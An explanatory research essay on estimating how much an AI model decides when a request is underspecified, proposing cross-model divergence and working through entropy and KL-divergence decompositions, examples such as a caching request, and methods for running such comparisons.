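# Estimating how much an AI model decides by comparing what different models do with the same vague request

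## Vague requests and the choices they leave to the model

People usually leave out some details when they ask an AI model for something, and the model fills them in. One way to estimate how much the model decides is to send the same request to several models and measure how much their outputs differ.

Suppose a programmer working on a small web service tells an AI coding tool to "add caching to this service". Caching means keeping a copy of an answer so that the service doesn't have to compute or fetch it again. The request is clear enough that most programmers would simply start working, but it leaves many choices open. The copies can be kept in the service's own memory, in a separate program such as Redis (a widely used in-memory data store), or in whatever cache the web framework already has. Somebody has to choose which answers to keep, for how long, and what happens to a copy when the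 data behind it changes. They also have to choose which copies to drop when memory runs out, and whether the service should carry on or fail when it can't reach the cache. The programmer mentioned none of these choices, but the code the tool writes a few minutes later includes a decision on each one.

### Gaps and defaults

An underspecified prompt is a request that several materially different outputs would satisfy equally well. A gap is one choice that the request leaves open, such as where to keep the cached copies. Two programs that differ only in spacing count as the same output. Which differences count as material depends on what the person doing the measuring cares about.

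Even requests that look complete can leave choices open. Mitsui (2026), in *Pinning Decisions Before Failure*, gives the example of a function that computes the volume of a sphere from its radius, where nobody has specified how it should handle a negative radius. A requirement detailed enough to settle every such question would already be the program. Mitsui also points out that these choices have no correct answer until a person supplies one, since competent programmers might choose differently.

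That last property separates a gap from a requirement the user has but didn't state. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), in *Implicit Intelligence*, use the request "Delete old documents to free up space". The user plainly doesn't want to lose active projects or files without a backup, so a model that deletes them has made a mistake, and if two models differ on this, they differ in competence. The best of the 16 models tested met all the unstated requirements in 48.3% of 205 scenarios. The paper kept only scenarios that at least one leading model failed, so this figure doesn't estimate performance on everyday requests. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, cover both gaps and unstated requirements with one definition. They call a prompt underspecified when it omits essential requirements, so that several valid but inconsistent behaviours remain possible. In their example,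 a user wants a week in China in July, and the travel assistant's instructions cover tone and forbid bookings but don't mention visas or weather.

The line between a free choice and an error isn't sharp. For example, keeping cached copies for an hour may be a free choice for a product list but a clear error for bank balances.

Models mostly fill gaps without telling anyone. *Ambig-SWE* (2025) tested coding models from 2024 and 2025 and found that they almost never asked questions, even about severely incomplete tasks, unless the prompt encouraged them to. It tried several degrees of encouragement, and one model, Qwen 3 Coder, never asked. Reading the finished work isn't enough to find out what the model chose, either. Mitsui built 40 programming tasks with one known gap in each, wrote two reference programs per task that differed only in how they filled it, and had three models write test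 suites from the same requirements. Of the 600 suites, 42.7% contained no test that could tell the two programs apart. When a model reviewed the requirement, tests and code together for places where the code might depart from what the user meant, it named the gap in 4 of 30 reviews.

A default is the option a model usually takes when a request doesn't specify one. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured defaults in *Precedent or Intent?*. They removed all existing examples from a small Python web service and asked coding agents (models with tools for editing and running code) to add a new function to it. The function could work in either of two ways, such as sending out a task's identifier as the number 1 or as the text "1", and the hidden tests accepted both. Each agent wrote the function 15 times, and an option counted as its default if it appeared in more than half of those runs.

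Defaults measured this way hold only when the model has no other guidance. When all the existing code in the service did the opposite of the default, the agents followed the code in all but one of 360 runs. So "the request" has to include everything the model reads, and a service that already uses Redis for something else may leave the model much less to decide than the programmer's five words alone would.

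### What produces an output

A language model computes, from the text so far, a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Software then draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. This drawing is sampling. Multiplying the steps together gives every complete output y a probability for a given prompt x:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

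A model has a distribution over answers to the caching request, and each run draws one answer from it. If 70% of the probability lies on programs that use Redis, about seven in ten runs will produce a Redis program, but a programmer who runs the tool once sees only one program and learns little about the other possibilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is, and at temperature zero the software always picks the most likely token. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) notes that runs can differ even then, because of how graphics processors split up the arithmetic and handle requests in batches.

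The programmer's words are also only part of x. A deployed system consists of a model, system instructions (standing directions that the user normally doesn't see) and a scaffold, which some papers call a harness. The scaffold is the software that passes those instructions to the model, gives it tools and lets it act, for example by reading files or running commands. Paixão, Tavares and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, intercepted the first message that 1,886 releases of five coding agents sent to their models. In the latest releases, that message ran from about 29,000 to 125,000 characters, and the user's part was under 0.1% of it. The test prompt was only 21 characters long, which makes the user's share unusually small, but a real request of 300 characters would still be at most about 1% of the message.

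Some of this added text settles choices the user left open. Most users never say whether code should have explanatory comments, for example. In 186 of 493 captured releases of the coding agent Claude Code, the instructions forbade the model to add any unless the user asked. Later releases instruct it to match how heavily the existing code is commented. A user who compared code from before and after that change would see a difference in style and might well attribute it to the model.

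Three parties give instructions that shape an output. The developer trains the model, the operator builds a product on it and writes the system instructions, and the user types the request. Anthropic distinguishes the same three parties in its guidance for its Claude models. Confusingly, OpenAI's documents call the operator the "developer". In Claude Code, Anthropic is both developer and operator.

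The user, the operator or the developer can fill a gap in a request. The user can write "use Redis", the operator can put the same words into the system instructions, and the developer can train a preference into the model, on purpose or by accident. Developers also plan for gaps that nobody fills in writing. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, sets defaults that users and operators can override. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says a model acting on its own should supply missing details while keeping its side effects under control. What a model "decides" may therefore reflect a choice made by people at the developer. Here, "decides" means only that the output contains one option and not another because of which model produced it, whether or not the model deliberated.

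### The proposal

Cross-model divergence is how far the output distributions of different models differ for the same prompt. Measuring it involves changing only the model while keeping the request, the system instructions and the scaffold the same. If the request had settled the matter, changing the model would not change the output. Any difference must therefore come from something the request left open, and the proposal is to treat the size of that difference as the amount the model decided.

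The premise holds only roughly, because models also fail at things that people did tell them to do. Yang and colleagues wrote prompts that stated some requirements and left others out, ran them on successive versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3, and checked which requirements the outputs met. When the version changed, accuracy fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of the unstated requirements, almost twice the rate for stated ones. These models date from 2024, and newer ones probably follow stated requirements better. The result supports the proposal, since changing the model affected unstated requirements more, but it affected stated ones too. A fair comparison therefore has to exclude outputs that fail the task before it counts any difference as a choice, much as Zhu and colleagues scored whether the code worked separately from which option the model chose.

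Comparing different models can reveal gaps in a request that asking one model many times would miss, because a model often sticks to one reading of a vague task. In *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026), all ten programs a model wrote for a task behaved identically for between 50% and 73% of a set of deliberately vague programming tasks, depending on the model and the variant. Mitsui cites a measurement of disagreement both within and between models from another study, Orchid. On tasks with an added ambiguity, two programs from the same model gave different results on 28% of inputs, and two programs from different models did so on 57%.

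Comparing models can miss a choice the request left open, because if they all make it the same way, the divergence is zero. Sometimes they do differ. In Amplifying's *Caching*, for example, a small comparison with 77 usable answers, three versions of Claude picked Redis 71%, 31% and 18% of the time. The experiment by Zhu and colleagues found almost no divergence. It tested four agents, built on models from two companies and running in two different scaffolds, and each sent the identifier out as a number in all 15 runs. The agents also agreed on the other five choices in the study, with a single exception in 360 runs. The experiment was designed so that either solution met the requirements, which left these choices as open as the choice of a cache. Yet an estimate based on cross-model divergence would put the models' share of the decisions at about zero.

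That zero is defensible. Zhu and colleagues observe that each of the six defaults is the most direct way to do the task in Python, while each alternative adds a conversion or wrapper that the task gives no reason for. A human programmer would quite likely have done the same, and perhaps the user would have too. On that view, the models were just following convention. But they could also agree because they all picked up a habit in training that no user wants. Telling these explanations apart takes information from outside the set of models.

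### Why anyone wants the number

Much of the demand comes from a worry about influence on a far larger scale than one programmer's cache. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of the economy, culture and the state without a sudden takeover, because AI systems gradually replace human work and judgement. They call for metrics of human influence that would detect this as it happens, such as the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems primarily make, the scale of unsupervised AI spending, and the proportion of widely consumed content created by people rather than AI systems. They concede that many of the systems in question have no external reference point to measure against.

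Counting the decisions an AI system makes requires a rule for when it has made one. If a board approves a plan that a model drafted from a two-line brief, the board formally decided, but it's not obvious whether the count should also include decisions by the model. A rough rule, based on cross-model divergence, is to ask whether another model would have drafted a different plan from the same brief. But this rule could badly underestimate AI's influence. If every firm's model fills the gaps in the same way, AI's influence on the economy could be very large while the divergence stays near zero.

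Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) uses another method. A classifier, itself a language model, listed the meaningful decisions in each of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and attributed each decision to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to do and what counts as done, and about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and what code to write. This method can give a figure for a single conversation without rerunning the request, which a comparison across models can't do. However, it counts only the decisions the classifier detects. The model reviews in Mitsui's experiment mostly missed a gap that was known to be there, so the classifier may well miss gaps that Claude filled without saying so.

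Nobody seems to have published cross-model divergence as a measure of what the model decides, so this account draws on related work on variance, similarity of outputs, coding agents and human contribution. The closest work is probably *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability*, which divides the variation in models' outputs on creative tasks among the prompt, the choice of model and repeated sampling. The part due to the choice of model is very nearly cross-model divergence. Interpreting it as the model's share of the decision requires further argument, starting with a definition of the whole decision.

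## What the model's share could mean, and which part divergence measures

Suppose the coding tool answers the caching request with a program that uses Redis. Estimating how much of that choice the model made means estimating its residual influence, the part of an outcome that the AI system settled and people's instructions didn't. At least three different quantities fit that definition, and their values can differ completely for the same program.

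The model's share could mean how much the outcome would change if somebody swapped this model for another, and cross-model divergence measures this. If every other model would have used Redis too, the swap changes nothing and the share is zero.

The model's share could also mean everything the request left open, which one might call the request's latitude. The programmer didn't say where to keep the cached copies, so the model decided. On this reading, that decision counts toward the model's share even if other models would make the same one, or if the model has no preference and in effect picks at random between Redis and the service's own memory.

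The model's share could also mean how far its choice departs from what the user would have chosen if asked. If the model chooses Redis, a programmer who would have chosen it too ends up with the same program either way, but one who didn't want another piece of software to look after ends up with something they would have refused.

The identifier experiment by Zhu and colleagues shows how much these can differ. The request left one either-or choice completely open, but the divergence was zero. The departure is unknown because nobody asked any users.

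Which quantity matters depends on the question. Someone choosing between two coding tools wants to know what switching would change. The worry in *Gradual Disempowerment* seems closest to departure, since AI systems that chose exactly what people would have chosen would produce the same economy. But latitude matters too, because people who never make a choice may lose the ability to make it differently.

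### Splitting the variation in two

Take one gap with a fixed list of options, such as "Redis" and "anything else". Somebody has to read each output and record which option it contains. Let pᵢ(k) be the probability that model i picks option k, meaning the share of its runs that would contain k if it ran the request very many times. Give each model a weight wᵢ, with the weights adding up to 1. The average model, m, picks option k with probability

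m(k) = Σᵢ wᵢ pᵢ(k)

Entropy measures how unpredictable a choice is:

H(p) = −Σₖ p(k) log₂ p(k)

The unit is the bit. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, a model that picks one of two options 90% of the time has 0.469 bits, and a model that always does the same thing has 0. (An option with probability zero adds nothing to the sum.)

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, compares two distributions:

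KL(p ‖ q) = Σₖ p(k) log₂ [p(k) / q(k)]

KL(p ‖ q) is the average extra surprise, in bits, for someone who expects choices to follow q when they really follow p. It is zero when p and q are identical and positive otherwise. Swapping p and q usually changes the value.

With these definitions, the entropy of the average model splits exactly into two parts:

H(m) = Σᵢ wᵢ H(pᵢ) + Σᵢ wᵢ KL(pᵢ ‖ m)

The left side is the pooled entropy, which measures how unpredictable the option is to someone who doesn't know which model will run. The sum of the wᵢ H(pᵢ) is the average within-model entropy, which remains even after that person learns which model it is. The remaining term is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is what "cross-model divergence" means from here on. The equation follows from writing log₂ [pᵢ(k) / m(k)] as a difference of two logarithms and taking the weighted average over models. The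 log₂ pᵢ(k) term gives minus the average within-model entropy, and the −log₂ m(k) term gives H(m).

*Nonextensive Generalizations of the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (Martins, Aguiar and Figueiredo, 2008) also identifies this last term as the mutual information between the option and the index of the distribution it came from, which here is the model. Mutual information measures, in bits, how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If knowing which model ran doesn't help predict the option, the mutual information is zero and swapping models doesn't change the odds of each option.

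Take the Redis rates from Amplifying's caching comparison: 71%, 31% and 18% for the three versions of Claude. With equal weights, the average model picks Redis 40% of the time, and its entropy is 0.971 bits. The average within-model entropy is 0.814 bits, which leaves a cross-model divergence of 0.157 bits, or about 16% of the total. So most of the unpredictability in this choice comes from variation between runs of the same version. (Small samples like this one tend to inflate the divergence, a problem that the next section deals with.)

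In this example, a divergence of 0.157 bits means that someone who knows only whether a program uses Redis can correctly guess which of the three versions wrote it 51% of the time, compared with 33% for a blind guess. Their best strategy is to name the version that picks Redis 71% of the time if the program uses it, and the version that picks it 18% of the time if it doesn't. The 0.157 bits is an average, and some versions are much further from the average model than others. The 71% version is 0.284 bits away, while the version that picks Redis 31% of the time is only 0.025 bits away. Using the 31% version instead of a random one from the pool would lower the chance of Redis only from 40% to 31%.

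Entropy suits options with no natural order. For scores, researchers can split the variance in much the same way. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, the choice of model explained 41% of the variance in the quality of outputs and repeated sampling explained 11%. For the number of ideas in an output, the shares were 51% and 34%. On both scores, the choice of model explained more of the variance than repeated sampling did, unlike in the Redis comparison.

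*LLMbench* (2026), a tool for reading models' outputs side by side, already uses the name "cross-model divergence" for something else, a mode that reports how much vocabulary two answers share. Two answers to its example prompt shared 22.8% of their distinct words. This measure counts every difference in wording, so two models that made the same choices in different words would still score as far apart.

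### What other researchers use the split for

Researchers who want to know when to trust a model's answer use the same split. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) treats disagreement between models as uncertainty about the choice of model, which is very close to the effect of swapping models. It starts from the observation that a model can repeat the same wrong answer. Asking it again doesn't reveal the error, but a second model that gives a different answer just as consistently does.

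In *CoE*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026) sorted models' answers to factual questions by meaning, then computed a score by adding the average within-model entropy to the divergence between models. Using 200 trivia questions and three small models, they tested how well this score separated wrong answers from right ones, on a scale where 0.5 is random ranking and 1 is perfect. The combined score reached 0.772, compared with 0.673 for within-model entropy alone. With two models the gain was much smaller, 0.683 compared with 0.666. This is modest evidence that comparing models reveals something that sampling one model repeatedly doesn't.

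When both parts are low for a gap in a request, every model has the same default. Sun and colleagues summarise low values of both parts as "We are very sure" and treat this as the ideal state. That makes some sense for a trivia question, where two different answers can't both be right, but a gap in a request has no correct answer to be sure of.

### Latitude is at least as large

The simplest measure of latitude is log₂ K, where K is the number of options that satisfy the request. Two options give 1 bit and eight give 3 bits. Pooled entropy cannot exceed log₂ K, as long as it excludes outputs that fail the request. Divergence cannot exceed pooled entropy. In the Redis comparison, divergence is 0.157 bits, pooled entropy is 0.971 bits and latitude is 1 bit.

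The gap between pooled entropy and latitude can be much wider than that. In the identifier experiment, where the agents neither varied nor disagreed, it was the full bit. Wu and Farnia (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, give a reason to expect a gap more generally. They compared models' outputs with the training data for the same inputs, using three model families whose training data is public. The outputs consistently had lower conditional entropy, meaning they varied less for a given input. The people who wrote the training data may have known things the input didn't mention, so some of their variation may not have been open to the model. Still, models' responses to a request probably vary less than the request allows.

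The same distinction applies to scores that use a single model. *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) bases its score partly on how hard a text is for a model to predict, given the prompt. That is closer to measuring latitude, or how much the prompt leaves open, than to measuring the effect of swapping one model for another.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence can't exceed the entropy of the weights, as Corander, Remes and Koski (2021) note for two distributions in *On the Jensen–Shannon Divergence and the Variation Distance for Categorical Probability Distributions*. For two equally weighted models, the limit is 1 bit. Suppose two models write programs that differ on 100 separate choices, and each model always makes the same ones. Treating the whole program as a single output gives a divergence of 1 bit, the same as if the programs differed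 on one choice, because the divergence is the mutual information between the model and its output, and one difference is enough to identify the model. To find how many choices depend on the model, one has to compute the divergence for each gap separately and add the results, which gives 100 bits here. The sum still treats the choice of a database and the choice of a file name as equally important unless someone weights the gaps.

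### Adding what users would have chosen

Departure needs a standard from outside the pool, a reference distribution. Let Q(k) be the share of users who would choose option k if someone asked them. Finding Q is difficult, and a later section discusses ways of doing it. Suppose for now that it is known. The models' average departure from Q is the weighted average of KL(pᵢ ‖ Q), and it also splits exactly:

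Σᵢ wᵢ KL(pᵢ ‖ Q) = Σᵢ wᵢ KL(pᵢ ‖ m) + KL(m ‖ Q)

The average departure equals the cross-model divergence plus the distance from the average model, m, to Q. *Strongly Convex Divergences* (Melbourne, 2020) calls this the compensation identity and states it for any set of weights. Corander and colleagues credit it to the mathematician Flemming Topsøe. It follows from log(pᵢ/Q) = log(pᵢ/m) + log(m/Q). The expectation of the second term under pᵢ, averaged over the models, equals its expectation under m, which is the distance from m to Q.

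Q has to give some probability to every option that any model in the pool ever picks (a condition on its support). If a model picks an option in 1% of its runs and no user would ever choose it, the average departure and KL(m ‖ Q) are both infinite, and the equation still holds but is no longer useful. This can easily happen in practice, because a survey of 50 programmers may miss an option that one in 200 would choose. The researcher would then have to merge rare options or give each of them a small probability. The divergence between the models stays finite, because the average model gives some probability to everything its members do. *An information identity reveals the geometry of deviation events* (2026) notes that the identity holds on any measurable space, which includes continuous choices such as how long to keep a cached copy.

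KL divergence is never negative, so the last term can only add to the total. Cross-model divergence is therefore a lower bound on the models' average departure from any common Q, an inequality that Melbourne also states. The two are equal only when Q is the same as m. Martins and colleagues make the equivalent point that, of all possible reference distributions, the average model makes the average departure smallest. So divergence is the departure the models would have under the assumption most favorable to them, which is that users, taken together, want exactly the mix of options that the pool supplies.

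Divergence omits KL(m ‖ Q), the term that reflects a shared default. A preference that all the models have in common moves the average model away from Q without making the models differ from each other. The omitted term can also be positive without a shared default. If one model picks an option 90% of the time, another picks it 50% of the time and users split evenly, the average model picks it 70% of the time. The omitted term is then 0.119 bits, even though only the first model differs from the users.

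KL(pᵢ ‖ Q) and KL(Q ‖ pᵢ) can give very different results. If a model always picks Redis when half of users want something else, its departure is 1 bit in the first order, which is used here, and infinite in the second, because users want an option that the model never supplies. The first order is more useful for comparing models because they often make the same choice in every run, as the agents did with the identifier, and the second can't distinguish between models when it is infinite for all of them. One could still argue that the infinite figure better reflects the position of the users who want something else.

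The lower bound doesn't depend on the order. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, use the reverse order, with the true distribution of the next token in place of Q. They average the models' log probabilities instead of their probabilities, and the average error again splits into disagreement between the models and the error of their average. They call disagreement the visible part and the rest, which includes errors that all the models share, the invisible part. A vague request has no true answer, unlike their problem, but disagreement still doesn't measure what all the models share.

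A study of metaphors gives an example of m without Q. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) asked each of 15 models 50 times for a metaphor about time. Of the 750 responses, 80.5% compared time to a river. The 617 responses that committed to a single metaphor had variety equivalent to 1.86 equally common comparisons, or a pooled entropy of about 0.90 bits. These figures alone don't show that the models are unusually uniform. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that homogeneity is a comparative property, and they criticise earlier work for collecting no human responses to compare with. If most people also compare time to a river, the models' uniformity only reflects a common human choice. Human metaphors would also be only one possible Q, since what people would write isn't necessarily what they'd want from a model.

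### An example with two options

Suppose a gap has two options, A and B, and users split evenly between them. Two equally weighted models both choose A 90% of the time. They behave identically, so the divergence is 0. The average model also chooses A 90% of the time, and its distance from the users' even split is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. The divergence omits this distance, which in this case is the models' entire departure from the users' split.

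If one model instead chooses A 90% of the time and the other 10%, their average is an even split, the same as users', so the omitted term is 0. The pooled entropy is 1 bit and the average within-model entropy is still 0.469 bits, so the divergence is 0.531 bits. Each model is as far from users as it was when both favoured A, so the average departure is still 0.531 bits, but divergence now accounts for all of it instead of none.

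If instead 90% of users want A, two models that both choose A 90% of the time agree fully with each other and also match users exactly, so their departure from users is zero. The table adds the case in which only 10% of users want A.

| Users who want A | How often the two models choose A | Divergence (bits) | Omitted term (bits) | Average departure (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% and 90% | 0 | 0.531 | 0.531 |
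| 50% | 90% and 10% | 0.531 | 0 | 0.531 |
| 90% | 90% and 90% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 90% and 10% | 0.531 | 0.737 | 1.268 |
| 10% | 90% and 90% | 0 | 2.536 | 2.536 |

Three rows have a divergence of 0, but their departures are 0, 0.531 and 2.536 bits, so a small divergence is compatible with almost any departure. If the divergence is large, some of the models must depart from Q, whichever single Q is chosen.

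### How to weight the models

The identities hold for any weights, so the mathematics doesn't determine which ones to use, yet the result depends heavily on that choice. For the two models that choose A 90% and 10% of the time, the divergence is 0.531 bits with equal weights. If the model that favours A handles 95% of all requests and the weights reflect that, the divergence between the same two models falls to 0.115 bits.

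Equal weights show what would happen if a user picked a model from the list at random. That seems right for a user who wants to know whether a choice came from the request or from the tool. But the result then depends heavily on which models are listed. Adding five near-identical versions of one model counts that model's habits five more times, which can raise or lower the divergence. Weights based on use reflect the requests people really send, so they suit questions about influence on an economy or a profession. But they make the divergence small whenever one model dominates, and in a market with a single model it would be zero however much that model decided.

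Whichever weights a researcher chooses, every term has to use the same ones. Sun and colleagues weight the models equally in the within-model part of their definition but allow other weights in the divergence. If the divergence weights are unequal, the two parts generally don't add up to the pooled entropy.

### Users who want different things

Q describes users as one population, so a model can match Q without giving each user what they want. Suppose half of users want A, half want B, and nothing in the request shows which. A model that picks A in half of its runs matches Q perfectly and has a departure of 0, while a model that always picks A has a departure of 1 bit. Both models give half of their users the wrong option.

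Matching Q can even be worse for users than always picking the most popular option. If 90% want A, a model that always picks A disappoints 10% of them. A model that picks A 90% of the time matches Q exactly but disappoints 18%, because it gives B to some people who want A and A to some who want B. The rate of wrong guesses is the better measure if the concern is individual users, but the distribution matters more if the concern is what AI does to a whole field, because a model that always picks A eventually eliminates B.

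A population may contain groups with different preferences. Suppose one group wants A 90% of the time, an equally large group wants B 90% of the time, and every model chooses each option half the time. The models match the overall Q but are 0.737 bits away from each group's Q. Using one Q for everyone can therefore understate the departure but never overstate it. The lower bound still holds because it applies to each group separately, and so to their average.

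Some evidence suggests that models differ more on questions where people differ too. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) had seven open-source models give each text one of two labels and computed the entropy across their answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the studies where human coders were less reliable, entropy averaged 0.201 for texts on which the coders agreed and 0.533 for texts on which they disagreed. Labelling a text isn't the same as filling a gap in a request, but if the pattern carries over, a large divergence between models will often mean that users would split on the choice too. Part of the departure that the divergence implies would then come from each model having a firm preference where people as a group have none.

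### Swapping the model also swaps the developer

Replacing one company's model with another's also replaces the choices people made in training it. Sun and colleagues trace disagreement between models to differences in training data and in alignment procedures, the later training that shapes a model's behaviour. People at each developer chose both, so a cross-model divergence of 0.5 bits measures the joint share of the models and the organisations that made them.

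If the pool contains several models from each developer, the same arithmetic can separate differences between developers from differences within them. Suppose one developer's two models choose A 90% and 70% of the time, and another developer's two models choose it 30% and 10% of the time. The total divergence is 0.325 bits, of which 0.278 come from the difference between the developers' averages and 0.047 from differences between models from the same developer. In the Redis comparison, all three versions came from Anthropic, so all 0.157 bits come from differences within one developer.

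This doesn't separate the model from its developer, though, because a new version from the same company also reflects new decisions by people there. Suppose one developer deliberately trains its models to prefer Redis, while another developer's model picks up the same preference from public code without anyone noticing. If both models choose Redis 71% of the time, their output distributions are identical, and no measure computed from those distributions can distinguish a company policy from an accident. This is a serious limitation for the worry about people losing control, because a deliberate policy gives a few people at one company a great deal of influence, whereas nobody chooses an accidental preference.

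Training several copies of a model from the same recipe would help with part of the problem. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues studied families of open models whose members differ only in their random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training. The members still disagreed about the next token. Across the public families, including some whose members differed in more than the seed, a tenfold increase in model size cut disagreement by only roughly 24% to 37%. So some divergence comes from chance in training that no developer chose. The study measured only single-token predictions, and nobody seems to have checked how often a change of seed alone would turn a Redis program into something else. Outsiders mostly can't check this for commercial models, because companies rarely release copies that differ only in seed.

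## Running the comparison and separating model differences from chance

The formulas so far treat each model's probabilities as known, but a researcher sees only a limited number of outputs. Over a few runs, two models with the same preferences will usually differ in how often they make each choice, just as two fair coins usually differ in how often they land heads. The researcher therefore has to show that the differences between models are larger than chance would produce.

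### Choosing the requests and listing their gaps

The researcher first picks requests from the kind of work the result should cover, then lists the gaps in each request and the options for filling them. The researcher should write most of this list before anyone reads the outputs. Someone who looks for gaps by comparing outputs will notice where models differ but miss the choices they all make the same way, which inflates the average divergence per gap. Running one model repeatedly won't reveal every gap either. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* found that the programs a model writes for the same task often all follow a single reading of it.

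Yang and colleagues compiled a similar list for their study of unstated requirements. About 35% of the requirements came from developers' existing prompts, 23% from a model's predictions of what might go wrong, and 42% from a model's criticism of real outputs. So reading outputs is a useful supplement, but it finds rare cases slowly. By their calculation, if a requirement applies to 20% of inputs and the model violates it half the time, someone has to inspect 29 outputs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one violation.

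It also helps to write a second version of the request that fills the gap, such as "add caching to this service, using Redis". If the models still differ on that choice, at least one is not following the instruction, and the researcher shouldn't count the difference as a choice the request left open. The second version should fill only one gap. Yang and colleagues found that GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 met a requirement 98.7% of the time on average when the prompt stated it alone, but GPT-4o met only 85.0% of requirements when the prompt stated 19 together.

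Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026), in *Same Text, Different Numbers*, show how misleading a comparison without such a control could be. They had seven models score 1,946 transcripts of companies' earnings calls on 13 measures. The prompt defined one measure exactly, as the number of words in seven listed categories, such as names, dates and sums of money, divided by the length of the text. The models' rankings of the transcripts agreed less on this measure than on any other, with an average correlation of 0.23, compared with 0.85 for the much vaguer "sentiment". Most of the disagreement about the word count was presumably error. Treating it as choice would lead to the mistaken conclusion that the models decided more on this precisely defined measure than on any of the others.

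### Choosing the models

Versions of one model aren't independent, because the same company trains them, probably on much of the same data, and a habit can pass from one version to the next. For a question about models in general, ten versions from two developers may amount to little more than two independent observations. Boustanifar and Mansouri took one model from each of seven developers, which avoids counting one developer's habits several times. But someone who wants to know what an update changed should compare only versions from a single family.

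Comparing model versions works best when each version gets the same inputs and the results are compared input by input. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026), models acted as peer reviewers of 24 research papers. Under one set of instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 would have accepted 19 papers that Opus 5.5 would have rejected, and Opus 5.5 would have accepted none that Opus 4.6 would have rejected. Chance would produce some changes in each direction, so this pattern is much stronger evidence that the versions differ than a gap between two averages from separate samples.

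### Keeping instructions, settings and dates the same

Every model should get the same system instructions and the same scaffold, but the result will still depend on which instructions and scaffold the researcher picks. The peer-review study tried several. When the prompt told the models to accept about 30% of papers, the two versions of Opus differed by 79 percentage points. When a one-line prompt replaced the system instructions of Claude Code, Opus 4.6 accepted only 57% of papers, Opus 5.5 didn't change a single rating, and the difference shrank to 43 points. The versions clearly differ in both cases, but no single number describes by how much. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, counts each scaffold as another variant of the prompt. A researcher with the budget could do the same and measure how much the difference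 between models changes from one scaffold to another.

It's less obvious what "the same settings" means, because a temperature of 0.7 can affect two models differently. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* therefore used each provider's defaults, which are also what most users get. Temperature zero is a poor choice for measuring divergence. Suppose a choice depends on a single token, and one model picks Redis 51% of the time and another 49%. Their true divergence is close to zero, but at temperature zero the first would always pick Redis and the second never would, so the measured divergence would be 1 bit.

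Providers can change how they serve a model without changing its name. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) repeated a measurement on a fixed version of a model. In June the model had reasoned before answering in 59% of runs, but in the repeat it did so in all of them. If a researcher runs one model in June and another in August, a change like this looks like a difference between the models. Running all the models over the same days in a random order avoids most of the problem, and recording the dates lets other people check.

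### Recording each choice

Next, a person or another model reads every output and records which option it contains for each gap. Yang and colleagues used a model or a short program for this, and a person who checked 1,095 of the model's judgements agreed with 95.6% of them. If the reader makes random mistakes at the same rate on every model's outputs, the measured divergence falls. A reader that favours models from its own family could create divergence where there is none.

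Requiring a fixed format to make the outputs easier to read can change their content. When one prompt in the creativity study asked for ideas with "no titles or colons", the models followed this instruction almost perfectly, but they also produced more identical ideas, including over 100 exact duplicates of some common ones.

Models sometimes refuse or ask a question instead of choosing. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) ran vague prompts 20 or 30 times each and excluded refusals. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, gave models survey questions about values and marked the variation between runs as undefined when a model refused, so that a model that always refused wouldn't look perfectly stable. That makes sense for a score, since a refusal has no number, but when the outcome is a choice, it's better to count "asked"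 and "refused" as additional options. A model that asks which cache to use leaves the decision to the user, which is surely relevant to how much the model decides.

Whether the researcher counts clarifying questions can greatly change the measured divergence. Suppose two models each pick Redis in 70% of the programs they write, but one asks a question first in half its runs and the other never asks. The divergence is 0 if the researcher excludes the questions and 0.311 bits if the researcher counts them, all of it from the difference in asking. Reporting differences in response type separately from differences in the choices made avoids confusion. *RADE* (2026) proposes a statistic that covers only response type. It is the probability that two versions of a system respond to the same request with different types of outcome, such as answering, declining or passing the request to a person.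 The statistic can't detect a switch from Redis to something else if both versions answer.

The researcher should also report how many outputs failed the task, because excluding them can distort the proportions. If a model picks Redis half the time, and half of its Redis programs fail while all the others work, only a third of its working programs use Redis.

### Splitting the variation in a score

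When the outcome is a score, a linear mixed model can separate the sources of variation. The score that model m gets on prompt p in run r is

Y_mpr = μ + α_m + β_p + (αβ)_mp + ε_mpr

Here μ is the overall mean, α_m is how far model m tends to be above or below it, and β_p is the same for prompt p. The interaction, (αβ)_mp, covers whatever is particular to one model on one prompt, such as a model that does unusually well when told to play a role. The last term, ε_mpr, is the within-model error, or the difference between one run and the average of that model's runs on that prompt. If these terms are independent, their variances add up:

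Var(Y) = σ²_model + σ²_prompt + σ²_interaction + σ²_within

Dividing each term by the total gives its share. Separating the last two terms requires at least two runs of each model on each prompt. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) measured how rewording a question affects whether a model answers it correctly, but they ran each version only once. They acknowledge that their estimate of the effect of rewording therefore includes chance variation.

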